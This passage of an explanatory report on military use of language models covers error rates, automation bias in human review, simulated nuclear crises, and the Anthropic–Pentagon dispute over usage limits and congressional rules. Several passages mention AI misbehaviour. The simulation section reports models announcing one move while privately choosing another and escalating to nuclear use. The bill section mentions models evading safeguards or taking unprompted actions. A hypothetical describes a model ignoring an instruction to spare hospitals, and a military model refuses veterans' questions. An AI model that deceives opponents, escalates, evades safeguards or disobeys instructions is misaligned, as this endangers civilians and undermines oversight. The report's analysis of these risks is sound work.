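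Pictures caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Results were worse still in *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive visual puzzles that require understanding three-dimensional space. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, or 26 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, or 41 percent. Misreading the image caused 57 percent of all failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. The models also misread pictures showing the results of their own actions, so a second look did not reliably correct their mistakes.

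The puzzle results do not apply to Maven's separate computer-vision models. They would matter if staff uploaded a picture and asked ChatGPT or Grok what it showed, or if the Pentagon let language models take over some of the image analysis.

### How small error rates add up

A small error rate can produce many errors when a system handles a lot of material. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe Maven or any other real system.

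Suppose a model prepares 1,000 items, such as descriptions of possible targets, and 2 percent of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, they miss 4. The table compares this case with a hurried review and with staff preparing fewer items without a model.

| Illustration | Items | Wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, careful review | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 80% | 4 |
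| Model, hurried review | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50% | 10 |
| Staff without a model, careful review | 100 | 4 (4%) | 80% | 0.8 on average |

In this example the model is half as likely as the staff to get an item wrong, but it handles ten times as many items, so five times as many errors get through. The Pentagon could truthfully report that its targeting had become more accurate even though the number of mistaken strikes had risen. Whether the total matters more than the rate depends on what the extra strikes achieve and whether the military would have carried them out anyway over a longer period.

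The number of uncaught errors is a poor guide to the number of deaths. An error may kill no one, for example if it only misspells a street name or if the building struck is empty, but one serious error can kill many people.

Errors also build up over a task with several steps. Suppose a model has to complete ten steps, which might include translating a message, identifying its sender, matching that person to an address and finding the address on a map. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all ten right about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). At 99 percent per step, the figure rises to about 90 percent.

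Real errors are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few difficult cases, such as messages in an unfamiliar dialect, more than 60 percent of the tasks may succeed, while the difficult ones go wrong at several steps. Checks between steps help, because someone who corrects a translation prevents later mistakes based on it. But each check takes time, and the military adopted these systems partly to save time.

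### Does human review catch the errors?

The number of deaths a model's errors cause depends heavily on how many of those errors reviewers catch, and nobody outside the military knows how many they catch in real targeting. Experiments show that people can accept a computer's advice without checking it enough, even when the decision is about killing. This tendency is called automation bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. A robot then gave its opinion. Participants reversed their judgments about who was a threat when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it look more human increased trust only modestly.

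The result is troubling because people changed their minds in response to worthless advice. But the participants had only their own uncertain judgment to weigh against the robot's advice. An officer using Maven can look at other intelligence, ask a colleague or wait for a new image, if there is time. The experiment shows what can happen when people lack those checks or skip them.

Better models may not solve this problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy and the general public, cites a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a model has a 2 percent error rate, a person checking its output sees 49 sound items for every bad one and has little reason to stay suspicious. If a better model makes half as many errors but the people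 checking it catch half as large a share, the number that get through may hardly fall.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also warns of the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who distrusted Maven might ignore a correct warning that a building was a clinic. Training therefore aims to teach officers to trust the system only when it is reliable, which requires knowing where it tends to fail.

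*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found more skepticism. Participants received advice on ethical dilemmas from either a robot or a person. Those advised by the robot often doubted its moral judgment, and none reported following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice.

That comment suggests why the two sets of findings may not conflict. People may doubt a machine's morals but trust its facts, and how to label a building is mostly a factual question. The participants were also describing their own reasoning, and someone who relied too much on a machine might not realize it.

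Time pressure makes careful review harder. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven could support 1,000 decisions an hour about choosing and dismissing targets. If 20 people split that work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious decoy, but not to investigate whether an old barracks has become a school.

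An Israeli intelligence source described even less checking of Lavender, a system that listed suspected Hamas members in Gaza. The source spent about 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human." According to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, Israeli forces largely ignored the system's 10 percent rate of false positives, people it wrongly marked as militants. Lavender was not a language model and American procedures may be stricter, so these figures do not apply to Maven. But the case shows that a military can knowingly keep using a system with a high error rate.

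### Simulated nuclear crises

A model can also give dangerous advice without getting any facts wrong. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied this kind of failure by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

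On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike against the other country or went further. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

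GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all of those it played against the other models, but in games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne concluded that a model that seems restrained in one test may become aggressive when time is short, so safety testers need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. This matters for military planning, which involves many deadlines.

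The design of the games explains part of the escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory that turn, and enough territory won the game, so a concession usually meant losing ground. Payne also built in accidents, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model intended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those games an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum, and in the third Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

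Payne acknowledged that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about every result. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios might have changed the models' behavior. The games had no human players for comparison, but Payne cited a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which earlier models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

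It is also unclear how well the results would hold up if someone repeated the games. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) explains that if a test's results change when researchers rerun it or alter irrelevant details, it cannot predict a model's behavior even in the same narrow setting. Payne ran six games between each pair of rivals, spread over different scenarios, which is too few to measure how stable the results are. All three models are also well behind those available in December 2026.

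The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how likely a model is to start a nuclear war, and Payne wrote that nobody was proposing to let models make nuclear decisions. They are better evidence that framing a problem differently can change a model's advice. An officer who tells a model that the strike must happen tonight may get a different recommendation from one who leaves out the deadline.

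### People make mistakes too

The most important reply to Khlaaf is that people are unreliable too. US forces bombed the wrong buildings long before language models existed. The relevant test is whether staff make fewer deadly mistakes with a model than without one.

On some tests of everyday reasoning, models have caught up with people. Nine people without specialist training averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text questions that include social situations and trick questions. The test's creators have crossed out their earlier claim that this score beat every model. The sample is very small and the test doesn't measure military skill, but the result makes it harder to assume that a person will notice every error a model makes.

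Models could also prevent some errors. A model could read every report on a site, including a recent one that a tired analyst would have missed. The Pentagon could use the same tools to check targets, though Khlaaf tends to describe AI as a way to choose them faster. The benefit depends on whether the Pentagon uses the time saved for checking or for more strikes.

Two analysts with different experience may disagree about a building, which gives their commander a reason to look again. But if hundreds of officers use the same model, it may mislead them all in the same way, and no disagreement will alert their commanders to the error. A shared flaw is easier to correct once someone finds it, however, because a single fix reaches every user. Keeping several companies' models available could also help, provided staff compare their answers and the models do not all make the same mistake.

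The military's main safeguard is that a person approves each strike. This protects against a model acting on its own, and people do catch errors, as they did with the mistranslated Arabic. But human approval prevents mistaken strikes only if the person has the time, information and authority to say no. The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment guarantees none of these, and approval alone is weak evidence that someone checked carefully.

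### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

The most useful test would give military staff realistic cases with known answers and compare how well they do with and without a model. The cases would have to include old records, poor images and deliberate deception, with staff working at wartime speed. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly calls for a focus on whether systems work in the conditions where the military uses them.

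Three results would matter most:

- **Total performance.** If staff with a model made fewer serious errors, including at high speed, Khlaaf's conclusion would be wrong for that task. If they made more, the military would need a very strong reason to keep using it.
- **Planted mistakes.** Testers could slip false recommendations in among sound ones. If reviewers approved both about equally often, human approval would offer little protection.
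- **Results in war.** Records could supply the rejection and error rates still missing for the Iran campaign, along with how many civilians died per strike and in total.

Almost none of this is public. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, concluded that the degree of human oversight over AI in the Iran campaign "remains unclear." The paper argued that if the military automates its estimates of civilian harm, the senior people responsible for the risk need to know how accurate those estimates are.

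The Pentagon has legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Realistic test cases could expose intelligence sources, and an enemy could use detailed error rates to learn how to disguise a missile launcher. The Pentagon could still show the full results to cleared members of Congress or independent testers and publish a summary. Khlaaf objected on PBS that the companies often evaluate their own systems, which she compared to grading their own homework.

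The military does not always seem to know when AI contributed to a strike, so secrecy may not be the only obstacle. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of a wave of attacks on more than 85 targets. Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify those targets. The military later acknowledged that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

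When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then undermined that answer by saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 the technology officer had described.

Khlaaf considers it trivial engineering to record whether a recommendation came from AI. Airwars noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had already created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, so at least part of the system can be labeled. But the label would have to stay with the information as it moves from intelligence report to target list to strike order. Otherwise, even an investigator with full access to the secret files might not be able to tell whether a model had contributed to someone's death.

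## Who should set the limits on military use?

Better evidence about models' errors would help the Pentagon decide where to use them, but it would not settle who should have the final say. The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the Pentagon in court, wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business." Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. The two sides disagree about whether a company can sell the military a model and still forbid certain uses.

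### The elected government should decide

The Pentagon and AFPI argue that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. In their view, a company that objects can decline military work, but it can't take the work and keep what Thayer called "a private veto over lawful operations." Emil Michael wrote on X that Lin's March injunction "seeks to upend the (president's) role as Commander in Chief," according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*.

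The argument is most convincing when the military depends on one supplier. Suppose a war starts and an officer needs the model for a job that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. The Pentagon cannot replace the supplier that night, so the supplier's terms matter far more than they did at signing. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure." AFPI wants the government to be able to treat a supplier's conditions on use as a supply chain concern once the company is closely involved in national security work, even if it does not intend sabotage.

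But accepting a supplier's conditions is also a decision by accountable officials. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two bans for about two years, and it could have rejected them or brought in a second supplier sooner. It did not lose its authority by signing a contract it later regretted. Its dependence on Claude was a problem, but having several suppliers solves it without a rule against supplier conditions.

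The Pentagon also did not consistently respect a company's right to decline. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The elected government includes Congress, which did not vote on "any lawful use" before Hegseth ordered it in his January memorandum.

### A maker that knows its product's failures may set conditions

Anthropic claimed the right to withhold its product from two uses, not to supervise military operations. Its case on weapons is that a developer knows its model better than a buyer does. The developer sees how the model behaves throughout training and across many customers, while a buyer's testers can try only a small share of the situations that might come up in war. It seems reasonable to let a developer refuse to sell its model for a task it expects the model to fail at.

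Technology companies also have a practical interest in being able to negotiate terms. TechNet and others' *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four trade associations, argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a national security finding. It warned that if an agency can do this, companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. The associations have a stake in the outcome because many of their members use Claude in products they sell to the government.

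Anthropic's expertise supports its ban on surveillance much less than its other ban. Its main fear about surveillance was that Claude would do it too well, and knowing how to train a model doesn't give a company special insight into how much privacy Americans should give up to catch a spy. Anthropic can still refuse to take part on grounds of conscience, as any company can.

A company can also drop its limits when its interests change. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in 2024 and Google removed its ban on weapons work in 2025, and neither needed anyone else's consent.

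### How other military suppliers set limits

The Pentagon already accepts limits from suppliers, but they usually work differently from Anthropic's.

A warranty leaves the decision with the buyer. If the Air Force exceeds the load a jet's warranty covers, the maker may not have to pay for repairs, but the Air Force has not broken a promise. Anthropic could have offered something similar by declining to vouch for Claude in a fully autonomous weapon and letting the Pentagon proceed at its own risk. That would suit a disagreement about reliability if only the buyer and seller bore the consequences, but civilians near the target, who have no part in the contract, would bear them too. A warranty also wouldn't help with surveillance, where the harm comes from a model that works as intended.

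Contractors may also restrict the technical data that troops need to repair equipment, which can force a unit to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. Congress has been trying to weaken these restrictions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would make contractors justify the restrictions and let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions, according to the committee's summary. D'Urso (2026), in *FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight*, reported that the House Armed Services Committee had also backed right-to-repair measures.

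A supplier has the most power if it owns the system and charges the military to use it. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision in an annual defense bill that appears to reject this arrangement for the planned Golden Dome missile shield. SpaceX and other companies had pitched the shield as a subscription, and critics feared that contractors could shut it off or restrict it for arbitrary reasons. The bill did not address similar arrangements for surveillance and targeting software, such as Maven.

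Unlike Anthropic, none of these suppliers restricts which lawful purposes the military may pursue, so the Pentagon had some reason to call Anthropic's terms unusual. But the repair rules also suggest a milder response than excluding the company. Congress could require an AI developer to justify each restriction and let the Pentagon override it in an emergency, as long as the Pentagon reported the override afterward. That would have addressed Michael's question about incoming missiles while keeping the limits in ordinary times.

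### What employees and outside groups did

Ninety-six employees at OpenAI and more than 600 at Google put pressure on their companies by signing open letters about military use of their models. The letters did not stop the work, and both companies now have classified agreements. But staff objections probably helped persuade OpenAI to renegotiate its surveillance terms in March.

Anthropic drew support in court from across the political spectrum. FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) came from five organizations, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) announced another brief on Anthropic's side in the California case. In the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges also supported Anthropic, and AFPI filed the only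 outside brief for the Pentagon.

These numbers are weaker evidence about who should set limits than they might seem, because a free-speech group can object to the government's retaliation against Anthropic and still think the Pentagon was entitled to reject the company's terms. The trade associations mainly defended predictable contracting.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology came closer to defending the limits themselves. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's advocacy of strict limits was "critical" because existing law does not protect Americans from AI surveillance. By that reasoning, a supplier's limits substitute for missing laws and would matter less if Congress passed those laws.

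### Congress should write the limits

A law limiting military use of AI would apply to every supplier and would outlast a change of chief executive or defense secretary. The public could also read it, unlike most of the text in the classified contracts. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put such limits in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy.

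**The October bill.** Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that it would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Those companies would have to:

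- disclose their security practices, who has access to their model files, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions;
- report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report a significant vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of finding that it is significant;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

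The $100 million threshold may not settle which agreements are covered. The 2025 prototype agreements had ceilings of $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, so coverage could depend on how the rules count a deal's value.

Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving toward deploying AI "without commonsense guardrails," while Banks emphasized foreign theft and insider threats. The bill's main provisions fit Banks' description better, since they regulate the companies' security and disclosures, not how the Pentagon uses the models. If OpenAI discovered that its model sometimes ignored an instruction to leave hospitals off a target list, it might have to tell the Pentagon within a week. The Pentagon could still let the model choose and attack targets if other rules allowed it. But the reporting duties would be a sensible response to Michael's fear of a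 secretly altered model, because they would cover every large supplier. No further action on the bill appears to have become public by early December.

**The 2027 defense bill.** The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft deals more directly with how the military uses AI. It largely follows a proposal from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The Arms Control Association describes several requirements beyond the familiar "appropriate levels of human judgment":

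- operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon's independent testing office must check that it works against an enemy that adapts;
- the Pentagon must keep a central record of failures and near misses;
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

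Records of target selection could help investigators in cases like Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's, where the military couldn't say whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed him. The testing requirement may be harder to carry out, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office by two-thirds. The nuclear ban covers the launch decision but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, a use Gillibrand proposed banning in June.

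The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee's version is much more detailed but does not directly address the Pentagon's existing power to waive reviews of autonomous weapons.

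Surveillance gets less attention, and the Senate draft's protections are less specific than those other Senate Democrats had proposed. The separate AI Guardrails Act would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to monitor people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. In the earlier example from Columbus, that could require the Defense Intelligence Agency to justify each of its 300 profiles, although the bill allows temporary waivers. Representative Valerie Foushee submitted an amendment on the risks of autonomous weapons and domestic AI surveillance to the House Rules Committee in June 2026, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

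The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate had failed to advance its own version on 14 July, 50-46. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's text with the Senate committee's. No final version appears to have become law by early December, which would not be unusual, since Congress has on average finished the bill in mid-November.

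The AI rules depend on a huge bill that lawmakers may oppose for unrelated reasons. The House decided to send the Senate a contested voter eligibility measure along with it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who had introduced her own proposal on military AI, voted against the committee's draft even though it included 43 provisions she had led. One of her complaints in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) was that Republicans had defeated an effort to limit the military's role at polling places.

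The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Hegseth, by contrast, wants new models in service within 30 days of release. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition of a major system leaves out any with fewer than 500 users a year. Maven easily exceeds that number, but a specialized targeting tool for a small unit might not.

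The main weakness of relying on Congress is that it may pass a law without banning the disputed uses. The Senate committee's draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Anyone who believes Congress should decide would have to accept that result, even if the law included neither of the bans Anthropic wants. Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them.

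### Companies should not decide matters of war at all

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies setting the limits on military use, whether they loosen or tighten them. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies could make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations." She said these include both the targets a model recommends and the guardrails that restrict a military's use of it.

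The law of armed conflict makes the state responsible for telling a missile depot from a grain warehouse. If a model puts the warehouse near the top of an officer's target list, decisions made by a company's engineers have influenced whom the military might kill. If the model refuses to produce a list, their decisions have hindered the operation. Neither Congress nor the military chain of command necessarily approved those decisions, and the engineers may not have been thinking about war when they made them.

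AFPI similarly argues that "profit-seeking corporations" should not define the terms of war, but it wants the Pentagon to be free to use commercial models for any lawful purpose. Khlaaf thinks the models are too unreliable for targeting. Removing a company's usage policy would therefore address much of AFPI's complaint but very little of Khlaaf's.

The difficulty with her position is that someone has to train the model, and a company that deletes its usage policy has still made many choices about how the model weighs evidence and when it refuses. The Pentagon could retrain an open model itself, but that might not remove the original developer's influence. EdgeRunner AI's military version of an open OpenAI model refused almost as many of the veterans' questions as the original did. A model built entirely by the government would avoid this problem, but it would be expensive and would leave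 no outside supplier to object to how the government used it.

Khlaaf could reply that the military chose targets without language models until recently and could do so again. Doing so would keep companies' training choices out of targeting, at least for this kind of AI.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Tests and records could resolve some of these disputes. Others are about who has the right to decide, and more information would help only a little.

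| Question | Fact or authority? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are current models too unreliable for autonomous weapons? | Fact | Realistic tests with known answers |
| Do suppliers' bans obstruct military operations? | Fact | Records of delays and refusals |
| Does the Pentagon use AI to profile Americans from purchased data? | Fact | Disclosure to Congress or an inspector general |
| Should the government be free to do that without a warrant? | Authority | Congress or the courts |
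| May a supplier forbid a lawful use? | Authority | Contract terms, within limits set by law |
| Who decides while the evidence on reliability is incomplete? | Authority | Congress, or the contract if Congress does not act |

Evidence about safety would affect the two positions differently. If tests showed that Claude could control weapons more safely than people can, Anthropic would lose its main reason for banning that use. If tests showed that Claude was less safe, Thayer could still hold that officials should decide, and expect them to reject that use.

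The hardest practical question is what to do before reliability tests exist. Anthropic wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons until someone had shown that the models were reliable enough. In his memorandum, Hegseth treated delay as the greater danger, which leaves those who want to wait to justify waiting. A measured error rate can inform the decision about whether to wait, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept and on whose behalf.
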